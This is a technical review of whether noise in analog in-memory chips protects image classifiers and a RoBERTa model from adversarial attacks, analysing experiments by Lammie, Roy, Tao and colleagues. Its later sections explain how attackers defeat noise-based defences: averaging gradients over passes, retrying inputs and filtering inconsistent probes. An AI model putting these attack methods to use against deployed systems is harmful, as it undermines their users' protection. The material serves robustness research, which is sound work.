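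$$\text{NF} = \text{average of } \frac{\text{ideal output} - \text{actual output}}{\text{ideal output}}.$$

An NF of 0.26 means the outputs were 26% too low on average. NF increases with array size and decreases with device resistance.

In the main experiments, Roy and colleagues used what they call non-adaptive attacks, which the attacker builds as if the network ran on exact digital hardware. They used PGD with 30 iterations, where the attacker knew the network's weights, and Square, where the attacker saw only its output scores. Square tries random changes to the image, keeps those that raise the loss, and stops when the network misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

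The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network. Colour values in these images run from 0 to 255, so $\epsilon = 1/255$ lets the attacker change each value by at most 1.

| Attack | Digital | NF 0.07 | NF 0.14 | NF 0.26 | Digital, 4-bit inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.44% | 90.35% | 90.42% | 88.34% | 89.84% |
| PGD, $\epsilon = 1/255$ | 19.64% | 17.56% | 46.12% | 54.98% | 55.29% |
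| PGD, $\epsilon = 2/255$ | 0.51% | 0.45% | 8.51% | 17.22% | 14.94% |
| Square, $\epsilon = 4/255$ | 9.29% | 36.47% | 73.79% | 71.18% | 75.85% |

The least exact array raised accuracy under the weaker PGD attack by 35.34 points. Assuming the attack corrected no wrong answers, it flipped about 79% of the digital network's correct answers and only 38% of the analog network's. The gains were smaller on harder tasks. Under the same attack, accuracy rose 22.69 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, from 5.78% to 28.47%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, it rose 9.90 points, from 0.40% to 10.30%.

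These gains are the best cases. Doubling $\epsilon$ to 2/255 cut the ImageNet gain to 0.40 points, and above that no array recovered any accuracy under PGD on any of the three datasets. The most exact array gave no protection against PGD on CIFAR-10 even at 1/255.

Roy and colleagues predicted each array's output with a small neural network fitted to circuit simulations. The same input therefore always produced the same output, so random noise does not explain these results. The attacker built the attack against one function and used it on a different one.

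The last column of the table supports this reading. Rounding the input image to 4 bits, without analog hardware, protected the network about as well as the best array and reduced clean accuracy less than the array with an NF of 0.26. The attacker didn't know about the rounding either. A change the attacker hasn't accounted for can apparently provide much of the protection that the analog errors did.

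The very large gains against Square are probably also due to its stopping as soon as the digital network makes a mistake. Its images therefore tend to lie just past the point where that network's answer changes, and a small shift in the computation can restore the correct answer. PGD continues for its full 30 iterations and usually pushes images further. This would explain why even the most exact array gained 27 points against Square but lost two against PGD.

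### Networks already trained to resist attacks

The networks in that study had no other defence. In *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021) repeated the non-adaptive tests on adversarially trained networks. Each step of adversarial training runs PGD on the current images and updates the weights on the altered versions. The strength of the training attack, $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$, ranged from 2/255 to 8/255.

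These results are for a ten-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, using the array with an NF of 0.26. Each cell gives digital accuracy, then analog accuracy.

| Training | No attack | PGD, $\epsilon = 2/255$ | PGD, $\epsilon = 8/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.85% → 86.51% | 1.02% → 6.53% | about 0% → about 0% |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon_{\text{train}} = 2/255$ | 84.55% → 75.98% | 69.42% → 66.26% | 16.2% → 27.79% |
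| Adversarial, $\epsilon_{\text{train}} = 6/255$ | 75.22% → 69.27% | 67.25% → 62.88% | 37.69% → 42.2% |

The analog hardware lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy when the attack was no stronger than those used in training, and raised it when the attack was stronger. Tao and colleagues explain that the network has already learned to handle images like those a weak attack produces, so the hardware only adds errors. A stronger attack fools the network, and the hardware's errors can then disrupt the attack.

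One exception to the rule was a CIFAR-100 network trained at 6/255 and attacked at 8/255, whose accuracy was 20.12% on digital hardware and 18.21% on the same array. Results under the Square attack were similar to those under PGD, with gains of up to 20–30 points at 16/255, the highest strength tested.

Adversarial training protected against strong PGD attacks far more than the analog hardware did. Under an attack of strength 8/255, the ordinary network's accuracy was about zero with or without the analog errors. Adversarial training at 6/255 raised accuracy on digital hardware to 37.69%, and running the adversarially trained network on the analog array added less than five percentage points.

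Adversarially trained networks also lost more clean accuracy on the hardware than ordinary networks did. On the larger array, they lost an average of 10.3 points, compared with 6.4 for ordinary networks, and one adversarially trained network lost 20. Tao and colleagues traced the difference to the later layers, where the same hardware errors distorted the outputs of adversarially trained networks more.

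They then ran the networks on digital hardware and added Gaussian noise to each layer's output, with roughly the same average and spread as the array's errors. The largest gain was 4.85 points, compared with 11.59 on the array. The rest of the array's gain presumably came from the way its errors depend on the particular inputs and weights, which random noise doesn't reproduce.

The simulations therefore leave open how much protection random noise would give on a physical device, especially when the attacker knows its general characteristics.

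### The chip experiment

Lammie and colleagues used the 64-core IBM HERMES Project Chip. Each core is a 256-by-256 array with four PCM devices per weight, so the chip holds about 4.2 million weights. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and then retrained it with simulated weight noise, taking the size of the noise from hardware measurements.

They compared the original network with the retrained one on four platforms:

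| Platform | Clean accuracy | Where they computed the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Software, original network | 88.42% | same platform |
| Software, retrained network | 87.80% | same platform |
| Digital accelerator, simulated, with 4-bit weights | 86.56% | same platform |
| Simulated model of the chip | 84.85% | same platform |
| Physical chip | 84.31% | model of the chip |

The difference between the first two rows comes from retraining. The difference between the second row and the last two is roughly what the analog hardware adds, although Lammie and colleagues made some further calibrations when they transferred the weights to the chip.

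The experiments used three attacks: PGD, Square and OnePixel, which alters only a few pixels. Square and OnePixel don't use gradients, so they test whether the hardware resists attacks or only makes the gradients that PGD needs unreliable. The chip processed each attacked image alongside its clean original, so that gradual changes in the chip would affect both about equally.

### How to read the success curves

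Each attack has two settings, the number of iterations and the magnitude of the change, which is $\epsilon$ for PGD and the number of altered pixels for OnePixel. Lammie and colleagues measured the attack success rate over a grid of both settings and capped the strength by hand, as they did for text.

Full grids would be hard to compare across platforms, so they plotted the success rate along a diagonal of each grid, from few iterations and small changes to many iterations and large changes. If a grid runs up to 10 iterations and a magnitude of 8, the midpoint of the curve shows the success rate for 5 iterations at a magnitude of 4. The curve leaves out combinations off the diagonal, such as 10 iterations at a magnitude of 2.

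The curve is a single slice through the grid, along which both settings rise together, although Lammie and colleagues describe it as indicating average behaviour. A lower curve means the attack succeeded less often along that slice. Two platforms could rank in the opposite order elsewhere on the grid.

The ranking was the same for all three attacks. The original network was the easiest to fool, followed by the retrained network in software, then the digital accelerator. The physical chip was the hardest to fool, and its simulated model behaved similarly.

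The benefit of retraining is consistent with *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (Mehonic, 2025), which found that training with simulated hardware faults significantly improved robustness, even when the simulation was only rough. A user could get the protection that comes from retraining without buying an analog chip.

The digital accelerator's place in the ranking is less likely to generalise. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes mixed findings on lower precision, including cases where robustness rises and falls as the number of bits changes. According to *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025), whether lower precision helps or hurts robustness can also depend on the strength of the attack.

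### How much weight the ranking can bear

Among the five platforms, lower clean accuracy always went with higher robustness. The noisier platforms may appear more robust only because they misclassified borderline images even without an attack, and the attack success rate excludes those images.

A rough calculation puts an upper limit on how much this could explain. Two-iteration PGD at a magnitude of 2 flipped 85.34% of the correct answers of a floating-point network about as accurate as the original. At 88.42% clean accuracy, that is a loss of about 75.5 points. The chip's clean accuracy was 4.11 points lower, or about 84.3%. If PGD would have flipped all the extra images the chip got wrong, the success rate would become 71.4/84.3, or 84.6%, which is less than a point lower. For an attack that flips half the correct answers, the same calculation gives 47.6%, or 2.4 points lower. The effect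 is therefore small for strong attacks but could account for small gaps between platforms under weak ones.

Random noise also puts the chip at a disadvantage in this comparison, because noise alone makes some images fail on the second pass.

However, the chip had one clear advantage, because the attacker computed the images used against it on a simulated model of the chip, but computed those for every other platform on the platform itself. Some of the images may have failed against the chip because the model didn't match it exactly. Attacks built from measurements of the chip itself succeeded more often, but still less often than attacks on the digital accelerator.

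The simulated model gives a fairer comparison with the digital platform because the attacker had access to the model itself. It was still harder to fool than the digital platform. But a model that resists the standard version of an attack may still be vulnerable to a version that averages over the noise.

### Other tasks and other kinds of hardware

Lammie and colleagues repeated the comparison in simulation with a much larger network on iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs of 10,000 plant and animal species. Clean accuracy fell from 60.09% in software to 57.66% on the simulated chip, which was again the most robust platform under all three attacks. The protection therefore isn't limited to small images or ten classes, but the evidence from physical hardware still comes from one small network.

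Unusual hardware does not always protect a model from attack. *Adversarial attacks on spiking convolutional neural networks for event-based vision* describes attacks on a gesture classifier running on a chip for spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. Adversarial patches made the classifier choose a particular label. They worked well in simulation and only slightly less well on the chip.

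Related work suggests that an attack's success rate can hide differences in how models fail. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) ran PGD on four spiking object detectors. Three lost most of their detections. The fourth, EMS-YOLO, kept 71% of its detections, but its accuracy score fell from 0.528 to 0.042, so its detections were almost always wrong. A monitor that only counted detections could miss such an attack.

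Kang and Baek attribute the difference to the type of arithmetic, because EMS-YOLO was the only one of the four that met all their conditions for running on a neuromorphic chip. One detector with its own architecture is weak evidence for that. The pattern also nearly disappeared under a stronger attack, which removed 89% of EMS-YOLO's detections. These experiments qualify the chip results only slightly, because they did not involve analog noise and because an image classifier, unlike a detector, always returns exactly one label. They are still a reason to record confidence as well as errors when testing a model on new hardware.

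### Which noise protects the network?

To find the source of the protection, Lammie and colleagues tested four versions of their simulated chip, each with only one kind of random error. They put the noise in either the weights or the outputs, and either drew it once (non-recurrent) or kept redrawing it during operation (recurrent).

The researchers adjusted each type of noise until it reduced clean accuracy by the same amount. Comparing the noise types at equal size would mean little, because weight and output errors are on different scales. The table shows the standard deviations after this adjustment.

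| Noise | 1-point loss | 5-point loss | 10-point loss | 20-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, drawn once | 0.279 | 0.389 | 0.470 | 0.631 |
| Output, redrawn | 0.285 | 0.410 | 0.493 | 0.665 |
| Weight, drawn once | 0.084 | 0.123 | 0.166 | 0.252 |
| Weight, redrawn | 0.076 | 0.125 | 0.164 | 0.240 |

Redrawing the noise hardly changed the amount needed. It reduced the variation in accuracy between runs, as expected, since a single unlucky draw no longer affects every image.

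They then ran PGD on the four versions that had each lost 5 points of accuracy. Output noise protected the network more than weight noise did, and redrawing the noise did not change how much either type protected it.

The result for recurrence is surprising because non-recurrent noise, which is drawn once and leaves the network fixed, still gave protection. Noise is usually thought to protect a network by being unpredictable, so that an attacker who computes a gradient on one pass faces a slightly different network on the next. If Lammie and colleagues ran the attacks against the same draw on which they later tested them, unpredictability can't explain the protection from non-recurrent noise. The noise must have made the network itself harder to attack, or at least harder for PGD. If they made a new draw between the attack and the test, the protection could instead come from the mismatch,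 much as in Roy and colleagues' simulations. The description of the method does not make fully clear which they did.

The evidence that output noise protects more is stronger than the explanation for it. Lammie and colleagues suggest that it protects more because its size, unlike that of weight noise, doesn't depend on the input. They conclude that this property, which they call the type of noise, matters and that the location of the noise has negligible influence.

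The experiment cannot separate the effect of input dependence from the effect of location, because all the noise in the weights depended on the input and none of the noise at the output did. The results fit equally well with the opposite conclusion, that location matters and input dependence does not. One way to test this would be to add output noise that grows with the size of the input. Input dependence would be the better explanation if this noise protected the network only as much as weight noise does, and location would be the better explanation if it protected the network as much as ordinary output noise.

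The versions with weight noise and output noise had the same clean accuracy but different robustness, so the protection isn't just a by-product of making the network less accurate.

Lammie and colleagues also compared the single-noise versions with the complete chip under all three attacks. On average, output noise alone gave the most protection and weight noise alone the least, with the chip and its full model in between. The chip lost only 4.11 points of clean accuracy, less than weight noise alone, while giving more protection. It is harder to compare the chip fairly with output noise alone, because output noise lowered clean accuracy by 5 points and more noise generally gives more protection.

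In a further simulation, they mixed weight and output noise in different proportions while keeping the loss of clean accuracy at about 5 points. PGD's overall success rose roughly in line with the share of weight noise. A designer who wanted protection from PGD would therefore prefer output noise to weight noise at the same loss of accuracy. For ordinary use, weight noise may be preferable, because Rasch and colleagues found that output noise was among the errors that damaged accuracy most.

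### What the protection costs

Lammie and colleagues varied the amount of weight noise to see how protection against attacks changes with accuracy. Attacks succeeded less often as the noise grew, but not linearly. Noise that lowered accuracy by 1 or 2.5 points gave some protection, though much less than the chip did. Weight noise alone matched the chip only at a standard deviation of at least 0.125, which lowers accuracy by about 5 points.

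They say that the chip's added robustness has no extra hardware cost. That is true for someone who already plans to use an analog chip to save energy, but someone choosing a chip for its security would have to weigh the lost accuracy against the added robustness.

Whether that price is reasonable depends on how often attacks occur. Roy and colleagues' figures allow a simple estimate. Their least exact array lost 4.10 points on clean CIFAR-10 images and gained 35.34 on images attacked at 1/255. If a share $p$ of all inputs are attacks of this kind, the array improves overall accuracy when

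$$35.34\,p > 4.10\,(1-p),$$

or when $p$ is above about 10%. The same calculation gives 41% for CIFAR-100 and 42% for ImageNet. Few systems face attacks that often. A low overall rate could still justify the hardware if each successful attack did much more harm than an ordinary mistake, but these are also the most favourable PGD results, from an attacker who doesn't know about the hardware.

Drift lowers clean accuracy further and tends to increase robustness. In a simulation of the CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy fell from 87.06% just after programming to 83.71% after a day and 80.87% after a week. The starting value is higher than the 84.85% reported for the chip model elsewhere, so the two simulations evidently differ in some setting. Robustness persisted over time and changed most in the first day.

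Engineers are trying to remove the errors that provide the protection. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* (Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews several methods, such as splitting each weight across several devices, adding error-correcting codes, and using digital hardware to refine an approximate analog result. Lammie and colleagues expect the inherent robustness of analog chips to decrease as the technology improves. They suggest that designers could keep some noise, or add it to other kinds of accelerator, and accept a small loss of accuracy.

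## Did the protection carry over to RoBERTa on textual entailment?

The protection carried over in simulation. Lammie and colleagues ran a fine-tuned RoBERTa on their simulation of the analog chip, attacked it with GBDA, and found that attacks succeeded less often than on exact software or 4-bit digital hardware. They plot the success rates but don't state how large the difference was. The experiment covers one model, one task and one attack, and several details of its design make it harder to interpret than the image experiments.

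### A model too large for the chip

The chip holds 4,194,304 weights, and RoBERTa has about 125 million parameters. Keeping the embedding table in digital memory would not help much, because the matrices in each of RoBERTa's twelve layers contain about 7.1 million weights, too many for the chip. The matrices from all twelve layers would fill just over 20 chips.

Lammie and colleagues therefore used their simulated chip. It assumes ideal 8-bit converters and adds Gaussian noise whose size they fitted to measurements. (The methods section also describes a separate read-noise term, taken from a table of measurements at each conductance, although the main text counts read noise as part of the output noise.)

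The image experiments give some reason to trust this model of the chip. The small ResNet was about equally accurate on the model and on the real chip, and attacks behaved similarly on both. But an input to RoBERTa passes through 48 analog multiplications in sequence, four per layer, compared with about nine in the ResNet. A mismatch too small to notice after nine multiplications could matter after 48. Nobody has checked the model against a transformer running on the chip.

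### What the hardware cost in accuracy

The language experiment used the same platforms as the image experiment, except for the physical chip. Retraining again added simulated noise to the weights, with a standard deviation of 0.08 relative to a weight of 1.

| Platform | RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|
| Software, original network | 86.20% |
| Software, retrained network | 85.72% |
| Digital accelerator, simulated, with 4-bit weights | 82.69% |
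| Simulated model of the chip | 81.96% |

RoBERTa lost 4.24 points of accuracy on the simulated analog chip compared with the original network, slightly more than the ResNet's 3.57-point loss. Most of that loss also occurs on the digital accelerator. Rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered the retrained RoBERTa's accuracy by three points, and moving from there to the analog model lowered it by only 0.73 more. Someone who chose the analog chip over the low-power digital accelerator would therefore lose little extra accuracy in exchange for whatever protection it adds.

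These drops in accuracy depend heavily on the simulation. When Rahman and Qian simulated RoBERTa on MNLI with different noise settings, its accuracy fell by only two points, without any special training. Their analog accuracy also varied by about 0.6 points between runs, nearly as much as the 0.73-point gap between the digital and analog platforms here.

As with images, the least accurate platform was the hardest to fool, so some of the apparent protection may come from borderline pairs that the noisy model gets wrong before any attack. If an attack flipped half of the retrained software model's correct answers, including every one that the analog model gets wrong without an attack, the success rate would fall from 50% on the software model to 47.7% on the analog model with no real gain in robustness. The same calculation gives a fall of less than half a point when the analog model is compared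 with the digital accelerator. Much larger differences would need another explanation.

### What the attack changed

Lammie and colleagues used the GBDA code that Guo and colleagues released, and varied the number of optimisation steps and $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$, the weight on the similarity penalty. They list five altered pairs with the settings used for each.

| Steps | $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ | BERTScore | Official label |
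|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.96 | contradiction |
| 16 | 50 | 0.89 | entailment |
| 32 | 75 | 0.95 | entailment |
| 64 | 100 | 0.91 | neutral |
| 128 | 200 | 0.94 | entailment |

In all five, the attack altered only the premise. If the whole experiment worked this way, it tested the weaker form of GBDA, because Guo and colleagues fooled RoBERTa less often by altering the premise than by altering the hypothesis. The analog model might protect less or more against altered hypotheses.

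The similarity scores also look better than they should. According to a note to the list, each BERTScore is an average for both sentences, and the hypothesis never changed. If the hypothesis counts as 1 in a simple average, the altered premise in the second example scores 0.78, not 0.89.

Two of the five alterations arguably changed the correct label. In the first, Poirot replies "Ah, ma foi, no!", and the hypothesis is that he agreed with what the speaker had just said. The attack replaced "no" with "mage", which left nothing in the premise to contradict the hypothesis, so the correct label is probably neutral. In the second, the premise asks whether someone wants to see historic sights and tour museums and art galleries, and the hypothesis asks nearly the same thing. The altered premise no longer mentions museums or galleries, so it no longer seems to entail a visit to them.

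Lammie and colleagues inspected altered pairs for changed labels when setting limits on both settings, but these two examples suggest that they missed some. They chose the five pairs as illustrations, so the true share could be much higher or lower than two in five. Any such pairs still distort the comparison between platforms. A model that still answers "contradiction" after the "no" has disappeared is counted as resisting the attack, even though it missed a change in meaning. If noise makes RoBERTa less responsive to small words, it could lower the attack success rate without improving the model. Having people relabel the altered pairs would show how much this affects the comparison.

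### The curve may not run from weak to strong

To compare platforms, Lammie and colleagues again plotted the success rate along a diagonal of the grid of settings. For images, increasing either setting makes the attack stronger, so the diagonal runs from the weakest attack to the strongest.

For GBDA, a larger $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ makes the attack weaker. If the correct label for a pair leads by 2.5 and the attacker wants a wrong label to lead by 5, the margin loss starts at 7.5, so an edit can reduce it by at most 7.5. When $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ is 25, an edit that lowers the BERTScore by 0.05 adds a penalty of 1.25, so it is worthwhile if it fools the model. When $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ is 200, the same edit adds a penalty of 10, which is more than it can gain.

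Lammie and colleagues say that the attack's magnitude is inversely related to $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$, but they don't say which way the diagonal runs. In their five examples, the number of steps and $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ rise together. If the diagonal pairs them the same way, the attacker gets more steps along the curve but also a larger penalty for each edit, and the curve leaves out the strongest combination, 128 steps with a $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ of 25. If the $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ axis is reversed, the curve runs from weak to strong attacks, as it does for images.

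All four platforms faced the same settings at each point on the curve, so their ranking at those settings is valid however the settings were paired. But with the pairing in the examples, the curve would not show how the analog model holds up under the strongest attack in the grid, and it could not fairly represent average behaviour over the grid. The full grid for all four platforms would show both, but Lammie and colleagues give it only for the analog model.

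The gradient also barely guides the attack in the single-step setting. With the higher of GBDA's two starting scores and RoBERTa's vocabulary, each original token begins with a probability of about 98%. At Guo and colleagues' learning rate, the first step moves a score by about 0.3 at most, which leaves the original token at 97% or more and makes no replacement token more than about 1.8 times as likely as any other. The attacker is in effect swapping an occasional token at random, up to 100 times, and keeping the first swap that works. "Mage" looks like the result of such a swap. Success at this end of the curve therefore reflects how RoBERTa handles random damage more than how it handles a well-aimed edit.

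GBDA also differs from PGD in having no fixed limit on how much the input can change. In PGD, no image on any platform changes by more than $\epsilon$. In GBDA, $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ sets the weight of a penalty for lost similarity. If one platform is harder to fool, the optimiser may reduce similarity further there, so two platforms with the same $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ can receive texts that differ from the originals by different amounts. Comparing success rates at equal BERTScore would be fairer. Lammie and colleagues say the analog model was more robust over a range of BERTScore values, but they don't list the scores for each platform.

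### Was the noise protecting the model or only the measurement?

The scoring procedure runs the model separately on the original pair and the altered pair, so on a noisy platform the two answers can differ even if the text is identical.

Suppose RoBERTa always gets 79.5% of pairs right and has an even chance of getting each of another 5% right. Its accuracy is then 82%. On a second pass over unchanged text, 1.25% of all pairs would go from right to wrong, and the procedure would record this as an attack success rate of 1.5%. The rate would be zero for software and digital hardware because they always give the same answer to the same text.

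Lammie and colleagues don't report how often the model's predictions on clean inputs change between runs, although they could have measured this by passing the original text through the same procedure twice. Rahman and Qian's 0.6-point variation in accuracy doesn't give this rate, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out in average accuracy. Many more individual answers may have changed.

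These random flips count against the analog model, so they can't explain why attacks succeeded less often against it. But noise can also undo attacks that had worked. GBDA's last stage draws sentences until one fools the model. On a deterministic platform, that sentence will fool the model again when the researchers score it, but on a noisy platform it may not, because the model's first mistake may have been due only to noise.

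Suppose the search finds a misleading sentence for 100 pairs on each platform, but on the noisy one, 20 of these sentences fool the model only half the time. When the researchers score the sentences, the model answers correctly on about ten, so the attack's success rate is about 90% instead of 100%. The noisy platform looks more robust, but an attacker who tested each sentence a few times before choosing it would close most of that ten-point gap.

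Lammie and colleagues also mention no repeats of the RoBERTa experiment, although for images they ran each noisy platform ten times and reported averages and standard deviations. Repeats matter because the simulator draws programming noise once for the whole network, so a single favourable draw could affect every test pair, and a larger test set wouldn't average it out. Sampling error is probably a smaller problem. If they attacked all of the roughly 10,000 pairs in the validation set, it would be about half a point for each success rate.

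Another possible explanation is that noise spoiled the gradients used by the attack on RoBERTa but left the model as easy to fool as before. The image experiments could check for this because they included Square and OnePixel, which find their changes without gradients. The RoBERTa experiment had no such check. TextFooler or BERT-ATTACK could have provided one, because both search by trying words and checking the model's scores. If they too had succeeded less often on the analog model, unreliable gradients could not have been the whole explanation.

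One aspect of the design does favour the result. The attacker optimised the text against the noisy model itself, unlike in Roy and colleagues' image simulations, where much of the protection may have come from the attacker's ignorance of the hardware. (If the simulator drew new programming noise between the attack and the scoring, some mismatch would remain.)

### Which pairs did RoBERTa learn from?

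Lammie and colleagues describe their training data inconsistently. In the main text, they describe MNLI as having 393,000 training pairs, but in the methods section they write that they fine-tuned RoBERTa on the matched validation set and tested it on the mismatched one.

Taken literally, this means that RoBERTa learned from about 10,000 pairs, or 2.5% of the usual training data, over ten passes. The test pairs would still be new to the model, since the mismatched set contains different pairs from different genres. The comparison between platforms would also be valid, because all four started from the same model. But a model trained on so little data might be easier or harder to attack than an ordinary RoBERTa, so the result would be less informative about the models people use.

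The accuracy is weak evidence that the model here was trained on more than a fortieth of the data. A normally fine-tuned RoBERTa that Guo and colleagues attacked scored 87.8% on mismatched pairs, only 1.6 points more than the 86.20% here. Training on a fortieth of the data would probably lower accuracy by more than that.

The methods section may name the wrong dataset, or Lammie and colleagues may have started from a RoBERTa model already fine-tuned on MNLI.

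### What one positive result can say about the move to language

Almost everything changed between the chip experiment and the RoBERTa experiment.

| | Image experiment | RoBERTa experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | convolutional network | transformer |
| Size | small enough for 4.2 million weights | about 125 million parameters |
| Input | pixels | tokens |
| Attacks | PGD, Square, OnePixel | GBDA |
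| Analog platform | physical chip and simulated model | simulated model only |
| Runs on noisy platforms | ten | no repeats mentioned |

Lammie and colleagues conclude that the added robustness extends to a different type of input and to much larger networks. Their result gives this limited support. If the measured gap is real, the protection persisted in simulation when the architecture, size, input and attack all changed together. One change could still have reduced the protection while another offset the loss. For instance, the noise might help a transformer less than it helps a convolutional network, but weaken GBDA more than it weakens PGD.

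Network size is the only difference between the image and RoBERTa experiments that was tested separately. The iNaturalist simulation used a much larger network but kept the convolutional design, image inputs and three attacks, and the analog model was again the most robust. No test isolates the architecture or the type of input. Attacking an image transformer with PGD would isolate the architecture fairly well. Running PGD on RoBERTa's embeddings would keep the image attack while changing both the model and the input, although the perturbed embeddings that fooled the model would not correspond to actual sentences.

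The positive result doesn't show how moving from a real chip to a simulated one affects protection, because there is no physical measurement to compare it with. It also doesn't show where RoBERTa's protection comes from. On images, output noise protected a ResNet more than weight noise did, but Lammie and colleagues didn't repeat that comparison on MNLI, so a designer who added output noise to protect a language model would be relying on evidence from an image network.

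### Later work on transformers and analog hardware

Searches found no replication and no later attack on a transformer running on analog hardware. Recent studies of these systems, including those by Rahman and Qian, Yao and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues, have measured how well they perform on ordinary inputs.

*Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) examines the key-value (KV) cache, which fixed-weight designs leave out. A generative model uses this cache to store the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. Putting the cache on analog arrays exposes it to noise as well, and the first and most recent tokens are especially vulnerable. The paper measures perplexity on ordinary text. It would be useful to know whether an attacker could exploit the uneven sensitivity by concentrating edits on those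 tokens.

A physical test now seems feasible. Feng and colleagues have run language models partly on a cluster of 16 analog chips, though these use flash memory, so a test on them might give different results from one on phase-change memory. Even the chip that Lammie and colleagues used could hold the weight matrices of a small transformer. With four layers and vectors of 256 numbers, the matrices would fill 48 of the chip's 64 arrays, and digital hardware would handle the embedding table and the attention products. Such a model would be less accurate than RoBERTa on MNLI, but attacking it both on the chip and in simulation would show whether the noise model holds for transformers at all.

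## Does the protection survive an attacker who allows for the noise?

Lammie and colleagues ran GBDA directly on the noisy, simulated analog RoBERTa, but apparently without adapting the attack to the noise. An attacker who knows about the noise can do better. Only an adaptive attack, one built with knowledge of the defence, can show whether noise makes a model harder to fool or just makes the inputs that fool it harder to find.

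### How noise hides a weakness

Suppose an altered sentence pair would fool a model on nearly every pass. A gradient attack should find it by repeatedly stepping in the direction that raises the loss. If noise changes the gradient on every pass, many of those steps go the wrong way, and the attack may run out of steps before it finds the pair. This effect, called gradient masking, makes the pair harder to find, but the pair still fools the model if someone finds it another way.

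Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways a defence can spoil gradients. It can use operations without a useful derivative, such as rounding. It can make random choices while the model runs, producing what they call stochastic gradients. Or it can chain so many computations that the gradient shrinks towards zero or explodes. An analog chip has the first two features, since its converters round and its circuits fluctuate.

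For rounding, they run the real operation forwards and pretend it was something smooth when computing the gradient. For randomness, they use expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over many random draws. If $f(x, t)$ is the loss on input $x$ under the random draw $t$, then

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\left[f(x,t)\right] = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x f(x,t)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(x,t_k).$$

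The attacker wants the gradient of the average loss, and can estimate it by running the same input $n$ times and averaging the $n$ gradients.

Suppose one coordinate has a true gradient of 0.1 and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging $n$ independent measurements divides the noise's standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$.

| Passes averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of the right sign |
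|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 58% |
| 25 | 0.1 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 98% |

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient for each input value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so if all of them were like the one in this example, a step based on a single pass would move about 1,780 values the right way and 1,290 the wrong way. If the gradient were averaged over 100 passes, only about 70 would move the wrong way.

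Averaging over passes doesn't remove programming noise, because every pass repeats the same errors. But an attacker working on the same chip doesn't need to remove those errors. They are part of the function under attack, so the correct gradient includes them.

### The defences that averaging broke

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from papers accepted at a leading 2018 conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but none had a proof. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partially.

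One of the six, stochastic activation pruning, randomly sets some of each layer's outputs to zero. Like analog noise, this randomness acts inside the network. Its designers had tested it with an attack that took a single gradient step. When Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at $\epsilon = 0.015$ (roughly 4/255) and to 0% at 0.031.

Another defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack left the network with 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet, and they said an attack that covered more of the random choices would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with an attack that averaged over the choices, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten passes.

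Roy and colleagues compared their simulated analog arrays with three software defences: activation pruning, random padding and 4-bit inputs. Against an attacker who knew about neither the arrays nor the defences, activation pruning kept 44.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an attack strength of 2/255, and the best array kept 17.22%. Athalye and colleagues had already broken all three kinds of defence, though at different attack strengths. Good accuracy against an unaware attacker is therefore weak evidence that a defence would withstand an aware one.

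### Trying the same input again

An attacker facing random noise can also simply repeat an attempt. If an altered input fools the model on 30% of independent passes, the chance of at least one success in ten is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%.$$

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness can itself make a defence more vulnerable to such an attacker, and that defences can often stay robust without it.

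The calculation fails when the 30% comes from programming noise. The input then fools 30% of chips every time and the other 70% never, so ten tries on one chip are no more likely to succeed than one try. One try on each of ten separately programmed chips would again give a 97% chance of at least one success.

An average over images can hide the same difference. A 30% attack success rate might mean that the attack succeeds on 30% of passes for each image, or that it always succeeds on 30% of the images. Lammie and colleagues ran each noisy evaluation ten times and reported means and standard deviations, which do not distinguish these cases. Counting how many of the ten attacks succeeded for each image would distinguish them.

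Researchers also disagree about when to count an attack on a noisy model as a success. Suppose an input fools the model on 30% of passes. Over ten passes, the attack almost always counts as a success if one error is enough, and almost never if all ten must be wrong. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues for judging the attack by the model's averaged prediction instead, because a classifier that is right on average can still err once by chance. The defence in that paper needed about 150 passes for a stable average.

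That rule is fair if the defender also averages over passes in actual use. But an analog chip normally runs each input once, and averaging 150 passes would lose the energy savings that justify the chip. For ordinary use, the relevant figure is the single-pass error rate if the attacker gets one try, and a much higher rate if the attacker can keep trying.

An attacker can also repeat probes to learn which results to trust. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated attackers who sent each probe several times and discarded those that drew inconsistent answers. It reports that this raised its measure of effective attacks by 16.7%.

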